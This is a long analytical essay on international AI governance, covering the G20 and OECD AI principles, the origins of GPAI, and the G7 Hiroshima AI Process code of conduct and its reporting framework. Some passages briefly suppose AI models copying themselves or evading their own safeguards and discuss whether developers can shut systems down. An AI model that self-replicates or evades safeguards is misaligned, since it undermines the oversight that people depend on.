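One objection to the G20 AI Principles is that so many governments could accept them because they required so little. Several of the duties apply only as "appropriate to the context" and in keeping with the "state of art". China and the United States can both support such a text while regulating AI in opposite ways. In a paper for INIAD, his university faculty, Sakamura described the OECD text as one of several that remain abstract. He wanted the G7 to agree on a process for making actual rules.

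Defenders can reply that an agreed text saves the next host from starting again. Saudi Arabia could strengthen a verb in 2020 because Japan had already secured agreement on the wording. Later hosts kept citing the principles, and the G20 texts of 2026 still cite them. China, Russia and the United States rarely agree on anything about AI, so a common reference has some value even if it is vague.

The principles gave hosts a shared vocabulary, and Japan probably could not have got a stricter text through the G20 by consensus. But the principles do little to constrain hosts, who can cite them in support of very different policies. Italy used them to promote AI adoption by small firms, and the United States could cite them in 2026 while arguing for fewer new rules.

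The drawback is greatest for frontier risk. The OECD could add a clause on overriding dangerous systems because it had a standing committee, a duty to review the text and a membership that mostly agreed. The G20 had none of these, and its wide membership was the reason to bring the principles there. As a result, China has supported a version with no provision for stopping an AI system.

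## Canada 2018 and France 2019: an international panel on AI

While Japan was taking its principles from the G7 to the OECD and the G20, Canada and France were promoting a standing panel of experts to assess the evidence on AI for governments. They chaired the G7 in 2018 and 2019, and their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reports on climate science. Their proposal led to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which 14 countries and the European Union founded in June 2020. GPAI still exists, but it never became the panel that Canada and France had proposed.

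### The Charlevoix Common Vision

G7 leaders first discussed AI at Taormina in 2017, according to the *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020). A year later, at La Malbaie in Quebec, they issued a separate text on it, the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

Most of the 12 commitments in the G7's 2018 Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence concern the economy. The leaders promised to promote the commercial adoption of AI, particularly by small firms and by companies outside the technology sector. They also promised to support research, retrain workers and protect personal data. In the last commitment, on trade, they listed forced technology transfer, unjustified requirements to store data locally and compulsory disclosure of source code as practices to address. Six of the commitments mention women or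 gender equality, which was a theme of the Canadian presidency.

Safety comes up in three commitments, each time as one item among several. The leaders wanted industry to do research on safety and assurance, and investment in AI to take account of possible misuse. They also promised to foster initiatives that "provide guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes". The last promise is the closest they came to the controllability principle that Japan had proposed two years earlier.

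The leaders attached no money or deadlines to any of this and assigned no organisation to follow it up. They did not mention an expert panel, though two of them had proposed one two days before.

### What the IPCC model implies

In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018), dated 7 June, Canada and France called for an "international study group" of government experts and specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group would have a small permanent staff and "must be able to work independently". A task force would report by the end of the year on how to set up the group.

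In a brochure on the national AI plan, the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research proposed "un GIEC de l'IA", using the French acronym for the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. The ministry wanted a source of independent expertise that could inform democratic debate and monitor ethical questions.

Two United Nations agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. Governments decide which reports they want and nominate experts, and several hundred scientists then review the published research and state how confident they are in each finding. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, while the scientists check that the wording still matches the evidence. A government that has approved a finding can't easily dismiss it afterwards, so climate negotiators can start from it. The IPCC does no research of its own and does not tell governments which policies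 to choose.

An IPCC report's official weight therefore depends on scientists writing it and governments endorsing it. Neither would have been simple for AI. Companies keep much of the evidence about their systems private, and AI can change a great deal during the several years an IPCC assessment cycle takes.

Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, announced the mandate of the International Panel on AI in December 2018, at a G7 conference on AI. Under the published mandate, the panel would "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members". This fit the IPCC model, in which governments also commission the reports, but the mandate did not provide for governments to approve the findings. It also gave the panel a second purpose, to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", which is hard to combine with neutral assessment because a body that promotes a technology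 would have trouble persuading people that its reports on it were impartial.

The eight suggested themes included access to data and the future of work, but not safety or loss of control of AI systems. Even if the panel had opened as planned, it would probably not have started with the risks of the most capable models.

### Biarritz and the American objection

France took over the G7 presidency in 2019 and used its powers as host to recruit members for the panel. It invited Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand to the meeting of digital ministers in Paris on 15 May. The G7's *Chair's Summary* lists Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, New Zealand, India and the European Union as having expressed interest in the panel, but not the United States. France planned to continue the discussion among the sherpas, who had three months left before the leaders' summit at Biarritz.

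The next day Navdeep Bains, the Canadian innovation minister, and Cédric O, the French digital minister, published a draft declaration listing ten values that members would share. The panel would have a steering committee, a secretariat and working groups, and the two governments promised to launch it formally at Biarritz, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

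The launch did not happen. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders only "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, "an initiative proposed by Canada and France", along with "other related initiatives". The new name no longer resembled that of the IPCC. That same month, the *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) had argued that governments should support the group and shield it from undue influence.

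Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, reported that by January 2020 the six G7 countries other than the United States were meeting every two weeks to prepare the partnership. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, explained to WIRED why her government was staying out. She feared that the group would be "too heavy-handed" and hold back AI development, and she thought it would duplicate the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed.

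O replied that democracies needed common rules if they wanted to avoid a Chinese model of using AI to control the population. The French and Canadian governments answered the charge of duplication by saying that the OECD would partly support the partnership, which would complement the OECD's own work on AI.

The United States, the only G7 country outside the project, took over the presidency in 2020. It joined on 28 May, after a virtual meeting of technology ministers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies had to counter China's misuse of technology and its companies' attempts to shape standards on facial recognition at the United Nations. His argument was close to O's, but he drew a different conclusion, saying in Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel* that his government had insisted the partnership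 "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

It is hard to know whether the rivalry with China or the narrower scope mattered more to Washington. The Americans had refused even after O raised China with their concerns in mind, which suggests that the change of scope was necessary. The pandemic may also have made cooperation on technology look more useful.

### How GPAI worked

The 15 founders were the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. Their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) announced four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The experts were also to study how AI could help countries respond to COVID-19. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, agreed to co-chair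 the group on responsible AI, and Science Business reported hopes that his presence would give GPAI immediate credibility.

The OECD hosted a small secretariat in Paris for the governments. Two centres supported the experts, one in Montreal and one in Paris under Inria, the French national institute for computer science. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, from the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, reports that President Emmanuel Macron had announced this arrangement in October 2019. Canada had already promised 10 million Canadian dollars over five years for the Montreal centre, and the province of Quebec another 5 million. Japan later added a third centre in Tokyo.

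GPAI also had a rotating chair. One member led for a year, supported by the previous and next chairs, much like the G20's troika. Unlike the G20, GPAI had permanent staff, so it did not have to start again when the chair changed.

Ministers adopted GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) in Tokyo in November 2022. The *Terms of Reference* still gave GPAI the IPCC's task, in language very close to the IPCC's own. GPAI was to assess "scientific, technical and socio-economic information" about AI on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", including options for "adaptation and mitigation", two terms from climate policy. Two paragraphs later, the document limited GPAI to applying AI and the OECD principles "rather than" developing "high-level AI norms or policy", and excluded national defence.

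The procedure gave more effect to the limits than to the task:

1. Experts proposed projects for the coming year.
2. A steering committee, half of it from governments, turned the proposals into a work plan.
3. The Executive Council, on which every member government sat, approved or rejected the plan.
4. The experts carried out the projects, unpaid, and took sole responsibility for the results.
5. Ministers "welcomed and discussed" the reports, and could issue recommendations of their own if they wished.

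Each report carried a disclaimer about whose views it represented. Governments therefore controlled which questions the experts studied but did not have to accept the answers, whereas in the IPCC governments control the questions and also accept the answers.

### Joining the OECD

The OECD's agreement to host GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a new one but failed to agree. When they met in New Delhi that month, under India's chairmanship, the secretariat's hosting was secured for only six more months. At the meeting, members promised to place GPAI "at the front and centre of shaping the future of AI", as quoted in Fortune IAS Circle's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2025).

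A group of 18 members then worked out two options, which GPAI (2024) describes in its concept note for the merger. One was to keep the existing structure but move the secretariat out of the OECD. The other was to combine GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI and keep the GPAI name. Governments chose the merger in March 2024. Their representatives approved the final terms on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object. The hosting arrangement was due to expire on 30 June.

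The merger took effect in July. All OECD countries became members of GPAI, and countries outside the OECD received equal rights in its decisions. This mattered to India, a founder of GPAI that had no vote in the OECD. The OECD also combined the two networks of experts, which brought its existing groups on AI risk, AI incidents and the future development of AI into GPAI. The four original working groups had not covered these subjects under those names.

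The merger also saved money. Each GPAI member had been contributing €54,000 a year to the secretariat. IndiaAI counted 29 members before the merger, so their contributions would have totalled about €1.6 million a year if all of them paid. Now the OECD's core budget covers most of the cost, and members that do not contribute to that budget pay €20,000 each. National governments still pay for the centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo.

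By 2026 GPAI had 46 member countries, plus the European Union, and more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Thirty-eight of the countries belong to the OECD, and the others are Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia were the newest members. A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, which Saudi Arabia had not done by the end of 2023. The requirement thus gave the OECD a way to extend its principles to Saudi Arabia, which had previously supported only the G20 version.

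Ministers met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. The work they discussed, as GPAI (2026) reports, included:

- tracking national AI policies, computing capacity and investment;
- widening participation in the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct;
- analysing new developments, including AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision;
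- adding open-source tools to a catalogue for trustworthy AI;
- writing a policy toolkit for governments, including some that are not members;
- studying the effects of AI on agriculture and other sectors.

The Hiroshima framework comes closest to addressing the conduct of frontier developers, but it relies on what companies report about themselves. The list does not include a regular scientific assessment of AI risks.

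### The plan and the result

| | Panel planned in 2018 and 2019 | GPAI under its 2022 terms | GPAI since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess evidence to guide AI policy and responsible adoption | Applied projects, no work on norms, policy or defence | Policy analysis, data and practical tools |
| Members | G7 countries and others that were interested | 29 by 2023 | 46 countries and the EU |
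| Money | A small permanent structure, with no published budget | Equal contributions to the secretariat, national money for the centres | OECD core budget, a €20,000 fee for others, national money for the centres |
| Who writes the reports | Independent experts | Working groups of experts | OECD staff, in consultation with experts |
| Who stands behind them | Not specified | The experts | All members, by consensus |
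| How members decide | Not specified | Two-thirds majority if anyone objects | Consensus |

Since the merger, the OECD secretariat has drafted GPAI reports instead of experts, and member governments must approve them before publication. This approval gives them more official weight than the experts' reports had. Experts can still run projects outside the official programme, but these get no money from GPAI's budget and carry a separate brand to distinguish them from the members' views. The IPCC combines independent authorship with government approval, which neither version of GPAI has done.

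### Achievements and criticisms

At New Delhi in 2026, GPAI's members praised it for building "important bridges between research and AI policy development", but they were judging their own organisation and did not name a law or decision that its work had changed. Its clearer achievement is its network, which brought India, Brazil and Senegal into regular work with the OECD countries on an equal basis and gave experts from universities, companies and trade unions a channel to governments.

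The Biarritz compliance score is little help in judging the project. Byrd and the G7 Research Group gave all eight members, including the United States, 100% on the AI commitment. But the leaders had promised only to "explore ways" to understand AI and share research and good practice. A member earned full marks for acting on three of the four parts of that promise, so the United States could have complied without joining GPAI.

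Parker's complaint about duplication turned out to be partly right. In their concept note, GPAI's members gave "reducing costs and duplication" as a reason for the merger and described the old arrangement as two overlapping secretariats. Some of the work GPAI now lists, such as the database of national policies, continues projects that the OECD began by itself. France and Canada could answer that GPAI gave India a vote, which the OECD had not offered, and that the merger kept that vote while removing the waste. Overlap may also be normal in this field. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI governance would consist of several institutions with related tasks instead of one.

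GPAI was also criticized for having no binding power. Simonite correctly observed before the launch that its advice would have no legal force and that it would lack the means to regulate companies. The IPCC has no such powers either, yet it has shaped climate negotiations. GPAI's weakness was instead that it had no finding that governments had commissioned, checked and accepted, and would have been embarrassed to ignore.

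China's absence is a more serious weakness for a body that was meant to assess evidence for the world. The Quint noted in June 2020 that many saw the new coalition as a counter to Chinese influence, and Kratsios had said much the same. Nearly every country belongs to the IPCC, including China, and the United States took part for more than three decades before President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2026, so the IPCC's findings are hard to present as one bloc's position. Defenders can reply that members with similar values agree more easily and share more. That argument is good for a club that runs joint projects but weaker for a scientific panel, whose conclusions should not depend on its members' political systems.

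### Surviving with a different purpose

The Canadian and French initiative has lasted very well for a G7 project. It has had staff and money for more than six years, and it survived both an American presidency of the G7 and the failure of its hosting agreement. Later G7 hosts contributed little to this. Canada and France kept paying for the centres, and the OECD was able to absorb the rest.

The successor to the 2018 proposal still meets, but the initiative lasted by giving up the function that had set it apart, assessing AI's risks. Others, including the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and a scientific panel at the United Nations, have since taken up that work.

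Canada and France could have started the panel without the United States in 2019. Six G7 countries and several others were willing, and scientists can review published research without American permission. The panel might then have kept its original mandate. But its findings would have had little influence on the US government, which was best placed to regulate the leading AI companies, and it might have struggled to get information from those companies. In return for American membership, the sponsors accepted a body that could not advise on rules. This was defensible in 2020, when few governments thought a scientific assessment of AI risk was urgent.

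This choice is also hard to undo, because any member, including the United States, can now block a change to GPAI's mandate. Under the 2022 terms, two-thirds of the members could have changed it. The concept note does invite members to review their working methods regularly, and the merged network has experts on risk and incidents who could contribute to an assessment.

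## Japan 2023: how the Hiroshima AI Process was made

Japan took over the G7 presidency again in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released. The group could already cite the OECD principles and use GPAI for joint projects, but it had no text on the large general-purpose models that had just reached the public. By December its members had agreed on principles and a code of conduct for the organisations that develop such models. They called the work the Hiroshima AI Process, after the city where their leaders met.

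### Why Japan acted

ChatGPT gained 100 million users in less than three months, according to the South China Morning Post's *G7 agree to pursue responsible AI amid rapid spread of ChatGPT use*. Governments were already taking different approaches to regulating AI. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a binding law with the heaviest duties for high-risk systems, and Canada had proposed its own bill in 2022. The United States had no general AI law. In July 2023 the Biden administration was still only announcing that it intended to pursue one, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

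A company selling AI in all these markets could expect different duties in each. Japan's answer was "interoperability", under which each country would keep its own rules but base them on shared principles, so that a company's work to satisfy one government would also help it satisfy the others.

In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University attributes the choice partly to Japan's weakness. Japan could not set standards through market power, as the United States could, or lead global standard-setting, as the EU could. It therefore did not try to change their rules and sought agreement on core principles instead. Japan was also fairly neutral between the two, and as the only Asian G7 member it could answer the complaint that the rules were Western. The Japanese government funded the paper, which may explain Ichikawa's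 confidence in Japan as a mediator but probably not the discussion of its weakness.

Ichikawa adds that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about AI that could threaten humanity's survival, and that Japan's strategy has focused more on interoperability than on reducing risks at home. This helps explain why Japan's first plans as host did not include frontier risk.

### From Takasaki to the December package

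The digital ministers met at Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they said that the discussion of AI principles begun in 2016 had helped lead to the OECD Recommendation. They endorsed an action plan on interoperability and planned further talks on generative AI, but set no date for them.

On 19 May the G7 leaders discussed digital policy over a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. According to the summary in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), they decided that ministers would discuss generative AI in a "Hiroshima AI Process" and report the results within the year. The communiqué of 20 May is vaguer. In it the leaders asked ministers to set up a working group that would discuss generative AI before the year was out, with help from the OECD and GPAI, but did not require a report. The leaders suggested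 that the discussions cover governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they did not ask for a code of conduct.

Japan followed the stricter reading, which required results by December, and asked the other members to say by 12 July what kind of framework they wanted. Table.Media's *International rules for AI* (2023), a report by a German news service, cited information from Brussels that the White House found this too slow and was making its own push. On 21 July, nine days after Japan's deadline, President Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies.

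Over the summer the OECD's staff drafted a stocktaking report from the G7 members' input. The members' main shared concerns were transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. The opportunities they saw included higher productivity, better healthcare and help with climate change.

On 7 September the ministers welcomed this report, published ten draft principles for developers and committed themselves to a code of conduct. Their video conference lasted one hour (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting*, 2023), so the working group must have settled the text beforehand.

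Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reported from government sources that the G7 reached final agreement on the code while Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, was visiting the United States. G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and code on 30 October in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day, and Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley opened two days later.

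The leaders also told their ministers to finish a wider package by the end of the year. The ministers endorsed it online on 1 December as the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, with a work plan for Italy's presidency in 2024. The leaders issued another statement on 6 December. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the American advocacy group CAIDP, lists it as the last of the 2023 documents.

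### What the package contains

The framework has four parts: the OECD report, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects, such as a competition for ideas to counter disinformation.

In October, the G7 leaders issued the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, which has 11 principles for developers. In December, the ministers extended these to "all AI actors", including businesses that deploy AI systems and people who use them. The extension applies only "when and as relevant and appropriate", because a user cannot, for example, test a model during its development. The ministers also added a twelfth principle on responsible use, under which everyone should seek to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others.

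The code has the same 11 headings as the developers' principles, with more detail under each. The two texts differ a little on training data. The principles say developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while the code lists transparency only as one measure they could take, and only the code mentions copyright.

Neither text sets a threshold for which systems count as advanced. Both refer only to "the most advanced AI systems" and give foundation models and generative AI as examples. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) suggests that the members wanted a definition that could keep up with the technology. The lack of a threshold also leaves companies to decide for themselves whether the code applies to them.

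### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary. Brackets mark the five actions most directly related to frontier risk.

1. Testing (frontier risk): companies should identify and reduce risks throughout development, and in particular before release. They should use outside testers as well as their own, and keep records of the results.
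2. Monitoring after release (frontier risk): companies should look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once a system is in use, and deal with them. They could, for example, pay outsiders who report flaws.
3. Public reporting: for every significant release, companies should publish what the system can and cannot do, which uses are appropriate, and the results of safety evaluations.
4. Sharing information and reporting incidents (frontier risk): companies should work towards informing one another, governments, researchers and the public about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
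5. Risk management: companies should adopt and publish policies for managing risks, including privacy policies, and train their staff to follow them.
6. Security (frontier risk): companies should protect their systems against hackers and disloyal staff. This includes limiting access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, since anyone who copies them can run the model.
7. Marking AI content: where it is technically feasible, companies should use watermarks or similar methods so that people can recognise what an AI system has produced.
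8. Safety research (frontier risk): companies should carry out and pay for research on reducing societal, safety and security risks, and are encouraged to share it.
9. Global challenges: companies should give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Technical standards: companies should help to develop international standards and use them where appropriate.
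11. Data: companies should manage the quality of training data to limit bias, keep systems from revealing personal or confidential data, and respect privacy and copyright.

### How far the code reaches on frontier risk

The most specific passage lists the dangers that companies should consider when they test. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and interference with critical infrastructure. The list also covers models that copy themselves or train other models, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The leaders had not suggested any of these topics in May.

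But companies need only attend to these dangers "as appropriate", and the code does not specify any result that should stop a release. Its one general prohibition is that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, this would rule out releasing a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, but in practice the developer judges whether a risk is substantial.

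The action on incidents is looser still, because the members did not define an incident, set a time limit for reporting one or name an authority to receive the report. The clause on getting around safeguards covers attempts by "AI actors", which in OECD usage means people and organisations. If a company's own model evaded its safeguards, the clause would cover the event only if the company treated it as a "dangerous intended or unintended" capability.

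The security action is meant to prevent theft and "unsanctioned release" of model weights, so a company does not breach it by deliberately publishing its weights, even though the company can't recall them afterwards.

The code also lacks the principle of controllability that Japan proposed at Takamatsu. None of the 11 actions requires a developer to be able to stop, override or repair a system. A company could test for self-replication, find it and reduce the risk without building a reliable way to shut the system down. The OECD did not add a clause on overriding systems to its own principles until May 2024.

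The members did promise to develop ways of monitoring whether companies applied the code, a promise that led to the reporting framework of 2025.

### Binding law or voluntary rules

Shortly after the summit, Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University wrote in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI* that the EU and Canada favoured comprehensive, binding regulation, while Japan, Britain and the United States preferred guidance for particular sectors. Since EU law also covers France, Germany and Italy, five of the eight delegations were on the side of binding rules.

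The G7 members had agreed from the start that policies should be "risk-based", but they meant different things by it. The EU's law sorts AI systems into four categories, from minimal to unacceptable risk, according to how people use them. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, each system is assessed by how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Habuka thought the shared meaning might be little more than the ordinary principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate.

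The members settled the matter by leaving it open, and the wording changed a little at each stage:

- In April the ministers recognised that "approaches and policy instruments" may vary across the G7, and wanted standards to come from "private sector-led" processes.
- In May the leaders kept the first phrase but dropped "private sector-led", and added that work on standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". This was a gain for the European position, though the public texts do not show who asked for it.
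- In September the ministers listed the possible instruments, "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments".
- In October the members left out the list and wrote that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches". Companies should follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

The "and/or" in the October text let the EU read the code as a stopgap until its law took effect, and let the Americans read it as compatible with having no such law. Vera Jourova, a vice-president of the European Commission, called the code a bridge until regulation was in place, according to Reuters' *G7 to agree AI code of conduct for companies*. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presents the code as an international complement to the AI Act.

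Lawyers advising companies were less impressed. Schildkraut and Millar (2024), in *The Illusion of International Consensus*, contrast the common code with the different approaches of the governments that agreed to it. In practice, following the code does not count as complying with any jurisdiction's law. Full interoperability would require the EU, for example, to accept a test report prepared under the code as evidence under the AI Act, and the members agreed to no such arrangement.

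Habuka and Socol de la Osa are more hopeful. They compared the code with the members' own AI policies and found a high degree of compatibility. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as they note, the code builds on policies the members already had, and a general text written that way will match most of them. They also point out that voluntary codes can acquire legal effects, since companies may write them into contracts, courts may consult them when deciding whether a company is liable for harm, and legislators may refer to them.

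### The White House commitments

The American text that Biden announced in July was a set of eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September. TAGAlliances' *White House Announces Voluntary Commitments from AI Companies* lists the commitments, all eight of which have a counterpart in the Hiroshima code.

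| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external, before release | The same, but throughout the system's life |
| Vulnerabilities | Help outsiders find and report them | The same, plus monitoring for incidents and misuse |
| Public reports | Capabilities, limits, appropriate and inappropriate uses | The same |
| Sharing information | With industry, governments, civil society and academia | The same, plus reports of incidents |
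| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | The same, extended to algorithms, servers and datasets |
| Marking AI content | Watermarks or similar methods | The same |
| Research | Societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | Societal, safety and security risks |
| Global challenges | Use AI to address them | The same |
| Risk management policies | No separate commitment | Adopt and publish them |
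| Technical standards | No separate commitment | Help to develop and use them |
| Training data and copyright | No separate commitment | Manage data quality, respect privacy and copyright |

The code repeats, almost word for word, much of the passage on testing in the full text of the American commitments, which already covered help with weapons, cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. Some of the code's wording also fits a pledge better than a text written by governments. The G7 members wrote that "organizations commit" to pay attention to certain risks, although no organisation had signed the code.

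Unlike the White House, the G7 had no list of companies committed to its code in October. Neither the code nor the American commitments provided for enforcement. The Associated Press observed in July that the American commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023)), and the same is true of the code.

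The European contribution is harder to trace. ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023) reports that the Commission helped develop both texts. Some of the additions look European. "Placement on the market", which appears in the first two actions, is a term from EU product law. The prohibition on systems that are "not acceptable" resembles the AI Act's category of unacceptable risk. Documentation, the origin of training data and protection of personal data were also subjects of European legislation. But Japan and Canada may well have supported these additions too.

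### How much was Japan's doing?

The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) calls the outcome "the world's first international framework". This is true only of frameworks for advanced AI systems, as the ministers specified in December, because the OECD had adopted its Recommendation in 2019. Japan also described the work as making international "rules", although all the texts are voluntary. Its officials had similarly played up the importance of the Takamatsu proposal after 2016.

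There is strong evidence that Japan did not originate most of the code's content. The commitments published in Washington in July account for eight of its 11 actions, including all five on frontier risk. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on those commitments to extend them beyond the United States. Inflection had signed the commitments and wanted them extended, but the texts support its account.

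Some of the code's wording comes from the G7's own earlier work. Under the code, organisations should respect the rule of law, due process, democracy and human rights while "harnessing the opportunities of innovation". The ministers had used nearly the same words at Takasaki in April, before the White House commitments existed. But the passage is in the preamble and would not require companies to do anything differently.

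Japan's main contribution was to the process. The leaders created the working group two months before the White House announcement, so when the American text appeared, negotiators already had a forum for discussing it with the Europeans and a deadline for finishing. Japan also supplied an unusually experienced chair, Yoichi Iida of the communications ministry. According to his conference biography from Asia Tech x Singapore, he had chaired the G7's working group in 2016 and the G20's digital task force in 2019, and the OECD committee on digital policy had elected him its chair. He therefore led both the negotiations and the committee through which the OECD handled the subject.

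Japan's position near the middle of the group also helped, as Tallberg's theory would predict. Japan shared the American preference for voluntary rules but was not trying to talk the EU out of its law. An American chair would have found it harder to persuade the Europeans that a document so close to the White House commitments was a joint text.

Without Japan, the White House commitments would probably still have spread to the main developers. The White House was already adding companies, including Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability AI in September, and Britain had a summit planned for November. It is less likely that the EU would have endorsed the commitments while negotiating its own law, or that all seven G7 countries would have asked the OECD to help monitor a common code. Takemi argues in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* that the process built cooperation more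 through questionnaires, consultations and meetings than through declarations. She has advised the Japanese government, but the order of events in 2023 supports her argument.

To get an agreed text in 2023, Japan gave up most of its influence over the content. At Takamatsu in 2016, it had offered its own principles and obtained only an agreement to keep talking. The 2023 text did not include the principle of human control that Japanese officials had wanted in 2016. No public document shows whether Japan tried to include it.

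## The Hiroshima AI Process after Japan's presidency

Japan's year as G7 host ended in December 2023 with a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, a work plan for Italy and a promise to monitor whether companies applied the code. Over the next three years, Italy had the OECD build a monitoring tool, Canada and France supported it, and Japan recruited governments outside the G7. By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had answered the OECD's questionnaire at least once. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI.

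### Italy hands the code to the OECD

On 15 March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento called for "tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct". These would cover only organisations that had chosen to follow it. The G7's digital working group then asked the OECD to develop the tools, and G7 leaders backed the work at their Apulia summit in June.

The OECD drafted a questionnaire with the help of a task force of 17 organisations, listed in the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the French developer Mistral took part, so companies that the G7 wanted to monitor helped write the questions. This probably made the questionnaire easier for them to accept, but it may also have kept out questions they would have found awkward.

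Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included developers, start-ups, universities and AI auditing firms. The G7 then planned to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand that participants could use. In October, ministers resolved to finish by the end of the year.

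The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, five weeks after that deadline and shortly before France's AI Action Summit in Paris. Canada held the G7 presidency by then. The delay did little harm because the OECD's staff did not change with the presidency.

### What the OECD asks

The original form, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

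| Section | Questions | Example of what a company describes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it tests a model before the model leaves development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it limits access to unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes the results of safety evaluations |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it shares information about incidents |
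| Marking of AI content | 2 | Whether it uses labels or watermarks |
| Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | What research it carries out or pays for |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Which of its projects support the UN's development goals |

Nearly all the answers are free text of any length. A company can write about one model, its whole organisation or both, and can mark a question as not applicable. Before submitting, it confirms that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

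The seven sections cover all 11 actions in the code, but none of the 39 questions names the dangers the code lists for testing, such as help with biological weapons. A company can therefore answer every question without disclosing whether it tested for them. It also does not have to say whether it could stop or override a system, a subject the code had already left out.

### One question, two answers

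The first question is how an organisation "define[s] and/or classif[ies]" different types of AI risk. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), whose title uses the common abbreviation for the Hiroshima AI Process, answers it in three steps:

1. OpenAI rates how capable a model is in several risk categories. A model rated "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks before release. A model rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it any further.
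2. The company also scores risks by their likelihood and their possible effect on users, the public and OpenAI itself. It then classes each one as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable.
3. It lists eight areas that receive particular attention, including help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, privacy, bias and human oversight.

In this answer, OpenAI commits to tying a model's release to a rating of its capabilities. But it does not explain what a model must be able to do to be rated "High", who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, or how any existing model scored. The thresholds are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a separate policy that the company had already published.

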